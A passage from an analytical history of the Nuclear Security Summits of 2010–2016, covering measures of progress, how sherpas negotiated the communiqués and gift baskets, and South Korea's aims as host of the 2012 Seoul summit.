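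Shortly before the March 2014 summit in The Hague, Kim thought it very unlikely that countries would meet either aim in full. Sixteen participating countries had not ratified the Amendment, including the United States and South Korea, the hosts of the first two summits.

### The Berlin announcement

The four-year goal also determined how long the series was meant to last. Samore said at a press conference in October 2011 that 2014 seemed the "logical" end point, because the four years would be over and the work could pass to the UN and the IAEA, but he left the decision to the leaders. Hahn Choong-hee, the South Korean sous-sherpa, said at the same press conference that it was "too early and too premature" to fix an end date, although he too wanted a summit in 2014 to check progress on the goal.

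In June 2013 Obama announced in Berlin that he would host another summit in 2016. By then his officials had known for more than two years that they would miss the original date. The announcement gave governments two more years and a new occasion for pledges, and put the final meeting in the last year of his presidency. Kim argued that it also put pressure on Obama, who would have to show that all vulnerable material was secure six years after other leaders had endorsed the goal.

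The plan for another summit in 2016 may have eased the pressure to report a success in The Hague, which would otherwise have been the last summit. There is no sign that governments withheld pledges as a result, and they announced more than 100 there. At the close of the meeting, Obama asked them to speed up over the next two years "so that we finish strong in 2016".

He had decided as a host, without waiting for the other leaders to agree that the series should continue. The timetable therefore depended on him more directly than the pledges did. Dozens of governments could promise to remove uranium or ratify a treaty, but they would have another deadline only if a country was willing to host the next summit.

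### Measuring the pace

Ratifications of the CPPNM Amendment are the easiest measure to interpret, because a country has either ratified or not. Holgate told Suzuki that the number rose from 20 in 2009 to 100 in 2016. The pace increased from about five a year over the first four years to more than eleven a year after 2009. Choubey reported after The Hague that the Amendment needed 25 more ratifications, which suggests that about 75 countries had ratified by then and that the pace held up until the end.

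The Amendment took effect in May 2016, two years later than the leaders in Seoul had hoped and a month after the final summit. Tobey credits political pressure from the summits with part of this progress, which is plausible because the yearly rate of ratification doubled, though some countries would have finished their legislation anyway. We also can't learn much about the guards at a particular site from whether a country has ratified. Bunn, whom Tobey quotes, observed that the Amendment requires countries to set national rules for nuclear security but "says nothing about what those rules should say".

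The rate at which countries got rid of all their weapons-usable material also rose. Choubey counts 52 countries that had such material in 1992. Fourteen of them got rid of it in the 17 years before the Prague speech, and 13 more did so in the next five years, about three times the annual rate. The comparison probably overstates the summits' effect a little, because much of the earlier period came before the Energy Department set up its dedicated removal programme in 2004, and shipments would have become more frequent anyway as the programme matured. Choubey credits the summits with much of the progress but not all of it.

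Other counts of the countries cleared range from 11 to 17, mostly for technical reasons. GAO lists 11 countries and Taiwan between April 2009 and December 2013, using the Energy Department's threshold of less than a kilogram of HEU to treat a country as cleared. BASIC names the same 11 and adds South Korea. Choubey considers plutonium as well as HEU, and includes Sweden, which is on neither list. The higher counts from Tobey, the White House and Holgate cover the period up to the last summit or later. Totals since American removals began also differ. GAO gives 26 countries and Taiwan by the end of 2013, while an NNSA spokeswoman told the trade publication ExchangeMonitor after its audit appeared that the number had reached 28.

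The pledges are even harder to count. Holgate's figure of 935 is more than three times Tobey's figure of nearly 300. She told Suzuki that hers adds up the specific commitments countries made over the four summits, which may include their shares in joint pledges. Tobey lists nearly 50 joint commitments separately. Different ways of counting joint pledges could alone produce a large gap. For example, 35 countries signed one gift basket in 2014, which could count as one commitment or 35. Analysts also have to decide whether a project already in progress, such as Chile's uranium shipment in 2010, counts as a new promise.

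Tobey counts more than 70 national commitments in 2010, more than 100 each in 2012 and 2014, and about 12 in 2016. Governments were still making promises at the last summit, where the number of gift baskets, or joint commitments, rose. But with no fifth summit to prepare for, individual leaders had little reason to bring national commitments, because they would not meet again to review whether those promises had been kept.

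### Slowing down while Obama was in office

Several measures of progress declined before January 2017, while a committed president was still in office, so the pace did not depend on presidential commitment alone. Tobey reports that governments converted 18 research reactors from HEU to low-enriched fuel in the five years up to 2009, but only 9 in the five years up to 2014. Seventy-four civilian research reactors were still using HEU.

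GAO's figure of 23 conversions for nearly the same period seems to contradict this, but its detailed list includes shutdowns too. A shutdown ends a reactor's need for HEU as well, and shutdowns had increased, mainly in Russia, so the fall in conversions overstates the slowdown. Conversions also fell because some of the remaining reactors could not switch until engineers had developed a suitable fuel, and summit dates could not speed up that work.

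The United States took until 2015 to ratify the CPPNM Amendment, which shows that the president could set deadlines for other governments more easily than for Congress.

The budget request is the most serious evidence against the administration, because the president writes it. A few weeks before the 2016 summit, Obama asked Congress for 24 per cent less for nuclear security cooperation than it had approved the year before. Tobey argues that the cut meant a real decline in the global effort, because American spending dominates such work worldwide. The administration replied that lower budgets were inevitable because it had finished many projects and work inside Russia had ended.

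The reply is partly right. Russia had received much of the American assistance, and once cooperation broke down, the United States could no longer spend that money on Russian sites. Tobey points out that as late as 2013 the administration expected to spend almost twice what it eventually requested for 2017. But that forecast predates the crisis over Crimea, so it isn't evidence of how much the government should have spent after losing access to Russia.

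The claim about finished projects is weaker. After the four-year period ended, the Energy Department planned to remove or dispose of another 1,029 kilograms of HEU and plutonium by the end of 2019, and to convert 27 more research reactors and medical isotope plants. ExchangeMonitor put the planned cost at $639 million. There was also American-supplied HEU at the 11 sites that US teams had not visited for two decades. Obama could have moved some of the money saved in Russia to this work. His last budget request suggests that nuclear security no longer had the priority he had given it in Prague.

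## How the sherpas prepared a summit

The summit dates put governments under pressure, but officials still had to agree on a text and prepare pledges before the leaders arrived. Diehl and Humphrey report that the guidelines for the first summit required each country to appoint a sherpa to prepare its position. The later summits kept this arrangement.

### Who did the work

In Holgate's account, a sherpa needed authority both abroad and at home. Other governments had to be sure that the sherpa knew the leader's goals and concerns, and the sherpa had to coordinate the ministries that would carry out the leader's promises. Authority at home was probably harder to get. A diplomat close to the president might agree to convert a research reactor and then find that the institute running it did not intend to do so.

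Governments chose different kinds of officials as sherpas. South Korea and the Netherlands, which hosted the 2012 and 2014 summits, chose diplomats. Kim Bonghyun, the South Korean sherpa, came from the foreign ministry. Piet de Klerk, the Dutch sherpa, had worked at the IAEA for five years and had chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. Australia chose the head of its nuclear safeguards office.

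The United States probably had three sherpas over the four summits, all from the White House. Samore was sherpa in 2010, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also calls him the sherpa during the preparations for Seoul. By February 2013 he had moved to Harvard. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was the White House coordinator for countering weapons of mass destruction during the 2014 summit in The Hague, so she was probably its sherpa. Holgate was the only senior American negotiator who worked on all four summits. She was still sous-sherpa in May 2013 but had become sherpa by 29 March 2016, two days before the last summit, when the Foreign Press Center, which arranges official briefings for foreign journalists, introduced her by that title.

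Holgate writes that many of the sherpa meetings were spent deciding who would speak when, how large each delegation could be and where everyone would sit. These were real problems because some fifty leaders attended and each expected to speak. Meanwhile, the sous-sherpas negotiated the communiqué and identified national pledges. They also heard briefings meant to give them a common understanding of nuclear terrorism and the tools for preventing it. Samore made the same distinction in 2010, saying that the sous-sherpas "get into the real details".

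The division of work is less clear in other accounts. In her article for the Arms Control Association, Duyeon Kim defines sherpas as the delegates who set the agenda and draft the communiqué. De Klerk, a sherpa, knew his draft well enough to worry about single phrases. Holgate was a sous-sherpa for most of the series, which may have influenced her view of where the serious work took place. The sous-sherpas probably did most of the drafting, and the sherpas dealt with whatever their deputies could not settle.

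### From first draft to final text

The host produced the first draft. Samore travelled to Seoul in early May 2011, ten months before the second summit, and in mid-June South Korea circulated a draft communiqué that laid out the agenda in some detail. The sous-sherpas met in Seoul that month and made their first edits. South Korean and American officials, as the current and previous chairs, then began revising the text together.

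This procedure gave the two chairs a good deal of influence. Any government could object to a sentence at a meeting, but the chairs decided between meetings how to reconcile the objections, and the next discussion started from their version.

South Korea also wanted a single document, rather than a communiqué and a separate work plan like those of 2010. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, officials feared that governments would treat a second work plan as a mere annex, and they wanted every pledge to carry the same political force. Samore came to regret the longer text. At a panel in Seoul, summarised in the Asan Institute's *Nuclear Security Summit* (2013), he recalled how hard it had been to build consensus on it, especially since much of the material was too technical for the negotiators to understand fully. He advised the Dutch to aim for something short and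 general. The Americans followed this advice in 2016, when they returned to a brief communiqué on the 2010 model and put the detail into separate action plans.

De Klerk became the Dutch sherpa for the Hague summit in mid-2012, a few months after the Seoul summit, and the sherpas met in Istanbul that November. One new idea under discussion was "international assurances", voluntary steps by which a government shows others that its nuclear security works. It might, for example, invite an IAEA team to review its sites and then report that it had followed the team's advice. It would not have to disclose operational details, such as when guards patrol the perimeter.

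The idea had come from outside government. Since July 2012, NTI had been bringing together officials, industry representatives and independent experts in private meetings it called the Global Dialogue. NTI's *Third Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities* (2013) describes how participants developed the idea in October 2012 and offered it to the sherpas in Istanbul a few weeks later. When the sous-sherpas met in The Hague in April 2013, they were already discussing how to put it into practice.

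At that April meeting the officials broadly agreed that assurances were a good idea. But some thought that sharing information might expose secrets or weaken the principle that each state is responsible for its own security. Others feared more bureaucracy and duplicated work. The name was also a problem because it resembled "negative security assurances", promises by nuclear-armed states not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. Some countries preferred to talk about "building confidence".

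NTI was promoting the idea, so it had a reason to overstate the idea's progress. But in an interview that autumn, *Securing the 2014 Summit* (Davenport and Horner, 2013), de Klerk confirmed that sharing information about nuclear security was one of two areas where the Dutch hoped for progress, along with cooperation between governments and the nuclear industry.

The sherpas met again in Ottawa in October 2013. De Klerk invited representatives of the industry's working groups to part of the session to describe their work so far. He wanted the industry's preliminary conclusions early enough for the sherpas to use them, though he added that the sherpas would ignore any recommendations they thought were nonsense. The draft communiqué then included the phrase "performance-based inspections", which he hoped would remain after further discussion. In these inspections, inspectors judge how well a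 company's security works in practice as well as whether it meets every item on a checklist.

De Klerk also gave the countries leading each gift basket time at the early sherpa meetings to tell the others what they were planning. He found from their reports that some baskets from Seoul were still very active, while others had been made mainly for the summit and had lost momentum after it ended.

The last big step in the preparations was a meeting in Thailand on 13–15 January 2014, nearly ten weeks before the leaders met. PIR Center (2014), a Moscow think tank that had held a preparatory seminar with the Dutch embassy, reports that the delegates there agreed the final text of the communiqué. Duyeon Kim, writing shortly before the summit, described the communiqué as "nearly complete", so officials may have left a few details open. Either way, the leaders had little or nothing left to negotiate.

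The pledges took longer to settle than the communiqué. In October de Klerk expected new joint initiatives to appear as the date approached and leaders began asking their staff what they had to offer. Less than two weeks before the summit, in NTI's *Future of Global Nuclear Security Policy Summit*, Sherwood-Randall declined to reveal some of the coming announcements because the leaders wanted to "shine in that moment". Much of the late bargaining must therefore have taken place inside governments, as officials tried to get pledges approved in time for their leaders to announce them.

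The preparations grew over the series. Samore counted three sherpa meetings and a number of sous-sherpa meetings before the first summit. For the last summit, the Nuclear Security Summit site lists sherpa gatherings in Washington (October 2014), Thailand (February 2015), Lithuania (July 2015) and Kazakhstan (December 2015), with a fifth planned for Sweden in February 2016 and a sixth at the summit venue just before the leaders arrived. Some of the extra work came from having to write five action plans as well as a communiqué. Holding meetings in different countries also gave those that would never host a summit a visible part in the process.

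### A wish list for every country

While the sous-sherpas worked on the common text, the Americans also negotiated with each country separately. US agencies first studied each participant and asked what single step would do most for nuclear security. Holgate told Suzuki that the answer depended on a country's history, expertise and the material on its territory. She called the result "a customized set of wish lists". The Americans wanted some governments to ratify a treaty or give money to the IAEA, and others to improve their regulations or deal with their own HEU.

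Once American embassies had delivered these requests, Holgate could follow them up regularly at the sous-sherpa meetings. Each foreign sherpa had to find out whether the energy ministry, regulator and treasury at home could agree. If they could, the request became a house gift. Governments could still refuse, as South Africa did over its HEU.

Japan's record shows how the requests could become more ambitious over several summits. At the first summit, Japan promised to set up a training centre, which required money but no surrender of nuclear material. It later agreed to send a large amount of HEU back to the United States, which Holgate counts among its most significant commitments. Before that commitment, Japan rewrote its nuclear regulations in response to the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and the new rules also strengthened security. Holgate calls the stronger security an unintended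 benefit of the response to the accident, so it should not count as a success for the wish list. She does not say which of Japan's other steps began as American requests.

The country-by-country approach made agreement easier, since a request to Japan needed only Japan's consent, whereas fifty-three governments had to accept every sentence of the communiqué. But the Americans needed specialists to assess some fifty countries, diplomats to press each request, and often money to pay for what a country agreed to do. South Korea and the Netherlands could chair the negotiations on the communiqué, but either would probably have struggled to run the country-by-country effort without American help.

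### Two phrases that consensus weakened

The 2010 communiqué's call to convert reactors applied only "where technically and economically feasible". Nobody defined "feasible" or named an independent judge, so each government could decide whether the call applied to its reactors.

Davenport and Horner asked de Klerk whether he could reduce such qualifiers. He said there would be ways, but that he had many "customers who insist on that phrase". When they pointed out that other customers must want something stronger, he replied that the debate was one-sided because it is difficult to argue against the idea that something must be feasible. He predicted that the Hague summit would end with similar wording.

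The consensus rule made this outcome likely, because deleting the caveat required every delegation's agreement and any delegation that wanted to keep it only had to hold out. The caveat's wording also helped its supporters, since opponents would not want to be seen demanding the impossible.

The caveat was partly justified because some high-performance reactors still had no suitable fuel. But a government could also use it to avoid the cost of converting an ordinary research reactor. More precise wording could have limited the exception to reactors without suitable fuel.

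De Klerk thought the case for low-enriched fuel also applied to military reactors in principle, but noted that the caveat could mean something very different for them. When his interviewers asked whether he meant submarines, he preferred not to be more specific.

Similar phrases, such as "as appropriate" and "subject to respective national laws and procedures", appear elsewhere in the 2010 communiqué. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that Washington had chosen consensus to respect sovereignty and avoid intrusive measures, and that American officials praised it as a way to bring countries on board. The Americans had therefore accepted weaker language in exchange for a larger group. To get around the need for consensus, De Klerk tried each new proposal in the communiqué first and left it to a gift basket if some governments could not agree.

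The Americans wanted the 2016 communiqué to include the leaders' "undelegatable responsibility" for nuclear security, which had been a topic at NTI's Global Dialogue. Tobey calls the sentence that remained, "We, as leaders, are conscious of our responsibility", a faint echo of the original idea.

The negotiators had removed the important part, the leaders' personal duty. A leader can be conscious of a responsibility and still immediately delegate the whole subject to a minister. The preceding sentence promises that "our countries" will make nuclear security an enduring priority, which again places the duty on the state. Governments had accepted that kind of duty in 2010, when they recognised the "fundamental responsibility of States" for all nuclear material, including the material in weapons. In 2016 they were unwilling to extend it to their leaders personally.

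Tobey blames reluctant leaders, but lawyers in some governments may have objected to a sentence suggesting that the prime minister could not delegate the job. In many countries, an independent regulator or a particular minister is legally responsible for nuclear sites.

Assurances and undelegatable responsibility came from the same series of private meetings, but assurances gained much more acceptance. Many countries were already doing things that counted as assurances, such as inviting IAEA reviews, and each could choose how much more to do. Under undelegatable responsibility, every leader would have had to accept the same personal duty, and reluctant leaders could not accept only part of it. Outside experts could evidently bring an idea to the sherpas, but they had more success with ideas that left governments a choice.

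### What the network added

In March 2014 Sherwood-Randall described a network of officials in 53 countries who were "in touch with each other every day". She said she woke up to emails from China, Pakistan, India, Europe, Latin America and Africa, and that officials also talked by video link. On another occasion before the summit, she told the Arms Control Association that this network had led to more cooperation between pairs of countries.

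Her description calls for some caution because she was promoting a White House project. Her inbox shows that many governments were in contact with Washington, but not that they wrote to each other. Contact with Washington still had some value, because an American official who needed to know who handled reactor fuel in another government now had someone to ask.

Holgate thinks the network's main effect was inside governments. VCDNP's *Nuclear Security After the Summits* (2016), an account of her talk in Vienna, reports her view that the sherpas could jointly pressure national bureaucracies, which "allowed us to get a lot done". A sherpa could tell a slow ministry that dozens of colleagues would ask about the matter at the next meeting. When Sherwood-Randall's teenage son asked why she needed summits to do her job, she gave much the same explanation, telling him that peer pressure matters.

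The preparations also informed people who would never attend a summit. Anne Harrington noticed that briefings for a leader passed through every level of the bureaucracy on the way up. De Klerk thought that leaders' attendance made governments examine their own arrangements more closely and ask, for instance, whether they had considered all the IAEA's recommendations or had enough staff at the regulator.

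When interviewers asked De Klerk how the summits had prevented nuclear terrorism, he answered that it is difficult to know what one has prevented, and that he would find it hard to argue that the summits' agreements had changed very specific things. His caution is worth taking seriously because, as the host's chief negotiator, he had every reason to give a more flattering answer. It applies best to the communiqués he was negotiating. There is better evidence for the effects of the house gifts, including Ukraine's uranium.

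The sherpas could not keep every government in the process. By early November 2014, shortly after the first sherpa meeting for the last summit, Russia had told the United States that it would not attend. Tobey reports that the Russian Foreign Ministry accused the organisers, among other complaints, of suppressing dissenting views on how the meeting should be run. The quarrel over Ukraine was very likely a larger reason, and changing the seating or drafting rules would not have resolved it. But the complaint suggests that a procedure the Americans found flexible could look to Moscow like American control.

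### Turnover and fatigue

The network depended on people who kept changing jobs. Duyeon Kim found that preparations for every summit still began with the questions "What is nuclear security, and why does it matter?" She blamed the technical subject matter, and said the arrival of new leaders and sherpas every few years made the problem worse. Newcomers had to learn the difference between safety and security, and then the history of each disputed phrase, before they could negotiate.

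The hosts were affected as well. De Klerk had not worked on the Seoul summit, and when his interviewers asked about the origin of gift baskets, he could only repeat what others had told him. Gill became head of the Indian foreign ministry's work on disarmament and international security in 2013 (Stimson Center, 2016), after two of the four summits. The Americans had an advantage because Holgate had been there from the start and could remember why a sentence was worded as it was. If several other countries had kept one negotiator throughout, the basic questions might have come up less often.

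Belgium had that continuity, but its sherpa, Ambassador Werner Bauwens, described a loss of drive. He told a conference in November 2015 that he had "done four summits with four different Belgian leaders", apparently counting the one he was still preparing. He compared the mood to that of tourists who feel they have already seen the sights, and said the loss of drive was normal.

Turnover among leaders and fatigue among sherpas need different remedies. A new leader may need another summit to learn why nuclear security matters, even though an experienced sherpa may be tired of explaining it. Bauwens had to deal with both problems, since he served four leaders and presumably had to introduce each of them to a subject he already knew well.

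Fatigue had set in long before 2015. Duyeon Kim writes that the political value of the summits was already declining before the second one, and that it took the Fukushima disaster to draw some leaders back. De Klerk also expected the summits' political effect to weaken, because "you can give a political impetus only so often". Neither offers a way to measure fatigue, and most governments kept sending delegations to the end. But Kim, De Klerk and Bauwens saw the process from different positions and all described a decline, so it was probably real.

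### Gill's argument about learning

Gill (2020) has a more hopeful explanation of what these meetings achieved. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of his history of the summits, treats the summits as a forum in which governments learned from one another. The IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, first made the case for nuclear security in a 1977 resolution. Gill thinks experts could have kept building understanding there, slowly and only as far as all the members could agree, but that the summits gave the work urgency.

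He tries to make learning something that a reader can check. In a review of the book, *Learning Lessons From the Nuclear Security Summit Process* (Sethi, 2020) lists the four signs of learning he looks for at each summit:

- governments abandon a position;
- they compromise or adjust a policy;
- they develop new ideas and a shared understanding;
- they put their compromises into practice.

He also records what they failed to learn. He had been India's sherpa, and the book reprints chairmen's summaries, accounts of sherpa meetings, and papers that countries circulated during the talks. Other scholars can therefore check his judgements against some of the evidence.

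In Sethi's summary, the sherpas' teams brought together experts from several disciplines and worked informally, with little regard for rank, which made it easier to settle disputes and take in new ideas. House gifts sped up the process, because a government that had to bring something to the next summit first had to find out what it needed to do. A crisis exercise at The Hague then gave the leaders themselves a lesson. Gill adds that the learning spread to technical staff at the IAEA in Vienna, UN headquarters in New York and Interpol in Lyon, and gave them a prominence they had lacked.

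Assurances are a good example of what he means. The idea was unfamiliar when it reached the sherpas in late 2012, and officials argued about its risks and its name, but within a year the host had made it a priority. The feasibility caveat is a counterexample, since its defenders had conceded nothing by late 2013. Samore also remembered negotiators who did not fully understand the technical parts of the Seoul text, which seems to conflict with Gill's picture of expert teams. Both can be true if the specialists stayed in the background while diplomats negotiated.

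A harder problem for Gill is separating learning from bargaining. A government that gives up its HEU has abandoned a position, which is the first of his signs of learning. But it may have done so because Washington offered money or a meeting with Obama, without changing its view of the danger. Bargaining explains Ukraine's decision at least as well as learning does. The difference hardly matters for the uranium itself, but it matters a good deal for work that continues after the summits, because a government that has learned why guards are necessary should keep paying them even without outside scrutiny.

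Holgate's own experience counts against the stronger version of his argument. The sous-sherpas' briefings were supposed to create a common understanding of the threat, but she later admitted that the summits had only hidden the lack of one. She had also hoped that diplomats at the IAEA would reflect their leaders' consensus, but wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that they had not.

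## How South Korea shaped the 2012 summit

South Korea was the first host that had not designed the process. It had no nuclear weapons, highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and most of its citizens worried more about North Korea than about terrorists. Its summit therefore shows how much another government could change a series that Obama had started for his own reasons.

### How Seoul became the host

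President Lee Myung-bak announced on 13 April 2010, during the first summit, that Seoul would host the second. Accounts differ on who approached whom.

The Korean press traced the choice of South Korea as host to a telephone call on 1 April. According to Lee Tae-hoon (2010), in *Obamas Trust in Lee Brings World to Seoul*, Obama called President Lee to offer condolences for the sinking of a South Korean warship on 26 March and to describe his new nuclear weapons policy. He then said the security summit should be held every two years and suggested South Korea as the next host. Lee replied that he would consider it positively. Officials in Seoul told the newspaper that Obama had been hinting at the idea since 2009, and that after the call he personally asked other countries that wanted to host to support South Korea instead.

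Bong-Geun Jun, a professor at the South Korean foreign ministry's research institute, writes in *Road to the 2012 Seoul Nuclear Security Summit* (2012) that Seoul accepted the role of host at a sherpa meeting on 9 April and that the leaders approved the choice by consensus four days later. He adds that Russia had been a strong candidate but decided against hosting. Pomper, in *The Seoul nuclear summit*, calls Russia Obama's first choice, and Michelle Dover, in an article for NTI, writes that Washington proposed Seoul after Russia had declined. But according to *Seoul Nuclear Security Summit*, a short briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, President Lee made the offer to Obama.

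The evidence best supports the version in which Obama asked. The newspaper published the date and content of the call within two weeks, and Jun quotes President Lee telling reporters that Obama had proposed Seoul. The CSIS version is a single sentence, written two years later, with no date or detail. Officials in Seoul had a reason to prefer the version in which the American president approached them, and Lee may well have let Washington know he was interested. Russia's refusal is plausible but less certain than three accounts would suggest, because they may all have the same origin. Pomper and Dover wrote about the summit together, and Jun cites their article elsewhere in his paper. None of them gives a reason for the refusal.

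### What South Korea wanted

In his 2008 inaugural speech, Lee had promised a more active foreign policy, under the slogan "Global Korea". South Korea was already due to chair the Group of 20 summit in November 2010, the first country outside the Group of Eight to do so. Duyeon Kim (2011), in *2012 Nuclear Security Summit*, describes the security summit as a chance to show the same leadership outside economics.

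South Korea also had a commercial motive. Its 21 reactors supplied almost 40 per cent of its electricity, and in 2009 it had won a large contract to build reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Pomper thinks Lee wanted a "global seal of approval" for the industry, and Duyeon Kim suggests the government may have hoped to advertise its 32-year accident-free record.

The third motive concerned North Korea. The summit would let Seoul contrast its own peaceful nuclear programme with the North's weapons, and the foreign ministry's work report for 2011 included a plan to use the meeting to persuade the North to disarm. In a mid-2011 poll that Jun cites, 36 per cent of South Korean respondents wanted North Korea to be a key subject of the summit, 15 per cent wanted nuclear safety, and only 10 per cent chose nuclear security, which was the summit's intended subject.

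South Korea had already removed its own highly enriched uranium (HEU), so it had none to give up as the summit's host. However, many participants also had little or no weapons-usable material, so a summit about securing it required little of them. South Korea could speak for these countries more easily than the United States could.

### Nuclear safety after Fukushima

In November 2010 the sherpas agreed on nine subjects for further study, and different countries volunteered to lead the work on them. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors partly melted down. By mid-April South Korea had added a tenth subject, the link between nuclear safety and nuclear security, and was leading the work on it alone.

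The South Korean sherpa, Kim Bong-hyun, explained why at a conference on the island of Jeju in May. In *Attachment B* (2011), he argued that attackers could deliberately cause the kind of damage the tsunami had caused, so the summit should discuss the safety of power plants as well as their security. He mentioned "baseline safety measures" and warned that ignoring safety would be a "hard blow" to the peaceful use of nuclear energy. That warning has little to do with terrorism, but it fits the interests of a country that sells reactors.

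The strongest opposition came from Washington. Dover reports that the Obama administration insisted on limiting the summit to nuclear security. Many American experts agreed, pointing out that other international bodies already dealt with safety at length. According to Jun, some governments warned that any new subject would "dilute" the effort to prevent nuclear terrorism. Others refused to accept duties that went beyond existing rules and might infringe their sovereignty. Combining safety and security was also difficult in practice, because safety experts learn from accidents by sharing information widely, while security officials try to keep details of a plant's defences secret.

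In what Dover calls an "uneasy compromise", the two governments agreed that the summit would discuss safety only where it overlapped with security. Hahn (2011), the South Korean sous-sherpa, described security as the "main theme" and safety as "complementary" in a December presentation, *2012 Seoul Nuclear Security Summit*.

The summit's *Seoul Communiqué* (2012) affirmed that nuclear plants should design and manage safety and security measures "in a coherent and synergistic manner". It also affirmed the need for emergency plans that cover both accidents and attacks. It welcomed IAEA meetings on how to keep safety and security measures from undermining each other, but set no baseline for safety.

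South Korea had put its subject on the agenda but given up the more ambitious part of Kim Bong-hyun's proposal. Duyeon Kim (2012) judges the result more generously, calling it the summit's most prominent achievement and crediting Seoul with overcoming "stiff opposition from its closest ally". She had campaigned for such an item since the spring of 2011, but her account of the opposition agrees with Dover's.

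### Radioactive sources and dirty bombs

Hospitals, factories and farms use radioactive sources that cannot fuel a nuclear explosion but could go into a dirty bomb. Before the first summit, governments argued about whether it should cover these sources. Jun explains that the Americans wanted leaders to concentrate on nuclear bombs because an attack with one, though unlikely, would be catastrophic. They thought a dirty bomb was likely but would do limited damage. In the communiqué that the White House published in 2010, the leaders merely recognised that nuclear security measures also have value for radioactive substances, and encouraged efforts to secure those too.

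Jun claims that the subject could not have entered the Seoul agenda without Fukushima, because the accident showed that "Fukushima-like radiological terrorism" could be both likely and highly destructive. He asks what would happen if an attack forced a city to evacuate everyone within 20 or 30 kilometres. But this argument confuses two dangers, because the contamination around Fukushima came from damaged reactors, and a bomb made with a source stolen from a hospital would release far less radioactive material. The first summit also already covered attacks on reactors, since its scope included the security of nuclear facilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a Washington research institute, still took the older American view when the leaders met in Seoul. It accepted that terrorists had a somewhat better chance of getting radioactive sources, but judged that an attack with them would be orders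 of magnitude less destructive than a nuclear explosion.

A better case for the item did not depend on Fukushima. Togzhan Kassenova, a Carnegie researcher, told a meeting in Seoul in November 2011 that these sources are widely dispersed and that many countries have no system for tracking them. But she doubted that a summit was the right place to deal with the problem, according to the Stanley Center's *Conference on the 2012 Seoul Nuclear Security Summit* (2011).

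Seoul deserves only part of the credit for progress on radioactive sources, because the subject was already moving forward before the accident. The sherpas had chosen it as one of their nine topics in November 2010, and Germany worked on it with South Korea. Gill (2020) notes in *The 2012 Nuclear Security Summit at Seoul* that the change brought the United States into line with allies such as Germany and France.

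The final text was much more specific than the sentence from 2010. The leaders urged states to secure their sources and encouraged them to set up national registers of the most radioactive ones "where required", adopt the IAEA's code of conduct and recover sources that had been lost or stolen. They also committed to working with the IAEA to encourage cooperation on advanced technologies, share best practices and give technical help to states that asked for it. South Korea could offer a system it had developed that uses satellite positioning and mobile networks to find a missing source in real time.

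### A place for Interpol

Interpol, which helps national police forces exchange information, had not taken part in the first summit but joined the negotiations at the sous-sherpa meeting in Seoul in June 2011. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the participating countries and organisations had agreed to add it. No government is known to have objected, and it is unclear whether South Korea proposed the idea or only welcomed it as chair.

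In 2010 governments promised to explore ways for customs and police forces to cooperate better, but did not mention Interpol. In Seoul the leaders encouraged states to share information on people involved in smuggling nuclear and other radioactive materials, including through Interpol's unit for preventing radiological and nuclear terrorism. Any sharing had to be "consistent with national regulations", so a government could still withhold a suspect's name if its own rules required it.

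### Keeping North Korea out of the text

South Korea had an obvious interest in getting fifty leaders to condemn North Korea's weapons. Kim Bong-hyun told the Jeju conference that they could not do so in the communiqué because governments had agreed at the first summit not to name individual countries. Non-aligned states had also been "adamant" that the North Korean programme belonged in meetings about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

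Jun proposed instead that the leaders discuss protecting North Korea's nuclear material as part of every state's general duty to guard its own material, and take up the weapons programme at a side event. President Lee had meanwhile offered to invite the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-il, if Pyongyang committed to giving up its nuclear weapons. Jun thought Kim was unlikely to come, since he had refused to visit the South even when relations were much better. Kim died in December 2011, which ended the argument over the invitation.

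Duyeon Kim wanted more, though she accepted that the leaders could not name North Korea. Her options included a vaguely worded appeal to all states violating the treaty to give up their weapons ambitions, and a separate statement by the chair. She recognised that the chair's statement would lose much of its force unless every participant endorsed it. Even the vague appeal would have been difficult to negotiate, since India, Israel and Pakistan were taking part and all had nuclear weapons outside the treaty.

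Kim Bong-hyun instead narrowed the negotiations. At the Helsinki sherpa meeting in October 2011, which he chaired jointly with Samore, he proposed five principles for drafting the text, and the other sherpas accepted them:

- nuclear security stays at the centre;
- the text continues the work of the Washington summit but shows progress;
- commitments and participation are voluntary;
- the summit creates no new regime;
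- participants respect Obama's four-year goal.

The first principle gave him a reason to reject any paragraph on a state's weapons programme, even one his own public would have liked. The principles also reassured governments that feared new obligations, and made agreement easier by ruling out much of what a more ambitious host might have attempted.

A month later, Kim Bong-hyun still told the November conference that the summit would send a "strong and firm message" about North Korea's denuclearisation. He could promise this because the message did not have to be in the communiqué, which does not mention North Korea, even indirectly. Duyeon Kim reports that South Korea and its allies delivered their message on the sidelines. Ho (2012) observed in *Seoul Nuclear Summit* that there was little open debate about North Korea or Iran. On the eve of the meeting, however, the first headlines had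 been about North Korea.

### How gift baskets began

The drafting principles left little room in the communiqué for governments that wanted to do more. Some of them made joint pledges instead, which were the first "gift baskets."

The idea of joint pledges seems to have taken hold late. Hahn's presentation in December 2011 mentions new national commitments but no joint ones, and Jun's detailed account of the preparations, published in February 2012, does not mention joint pledges. The 13 joint statements covered subjects including radioactive materials, information security, transport security and denser low-enriched fuel, according to the Nuclear Security Summit 2016 site. But the sherpas had been studying the first three since 2010, led by Germany, Britain and Japan respectively. It would have been natural for a country that had spent a year studying a problem to look for partners who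 would act on it.

Membership in the joint efforts varied widely. The White House published a statement by 24 members of the Global Partnership, including Russia, and a statement by a different group on a kit to help countries write nuclear security laws. Only four countries joined the fuel project, for which South Korea had developed the technology.

There is little documentation of why particular governments declined to sign particular statements in 2012. Some probably refused for the same reasons they had objected during the drafting of the communiqué, since a government that rejected extra duties in a consensus text had no reason to accept them in a smaller group. Others may have had nothing to contribute because they lacked the relevant reactors or industry. After the 2014 summit, a European official similarly wrote to the Arms Control Association that the communiqué could not contain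 the most advanced ideas because not all countries were ready to take certain steps.

Countries continued to make individual pledges alongside the new format. According to the Arms Control Association, 49 of the 53 countries did so in Seoul, compared with 30 in Washington. Governments also began to submit voluntary national progress reports, which other participants could check.

### The two texts compared

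The table compares the main provisions of the two Washington documents, the communiqué and the Work Plan, with those of the single Seoul text.

| Subject | Washington, 2010 | Seoul, 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
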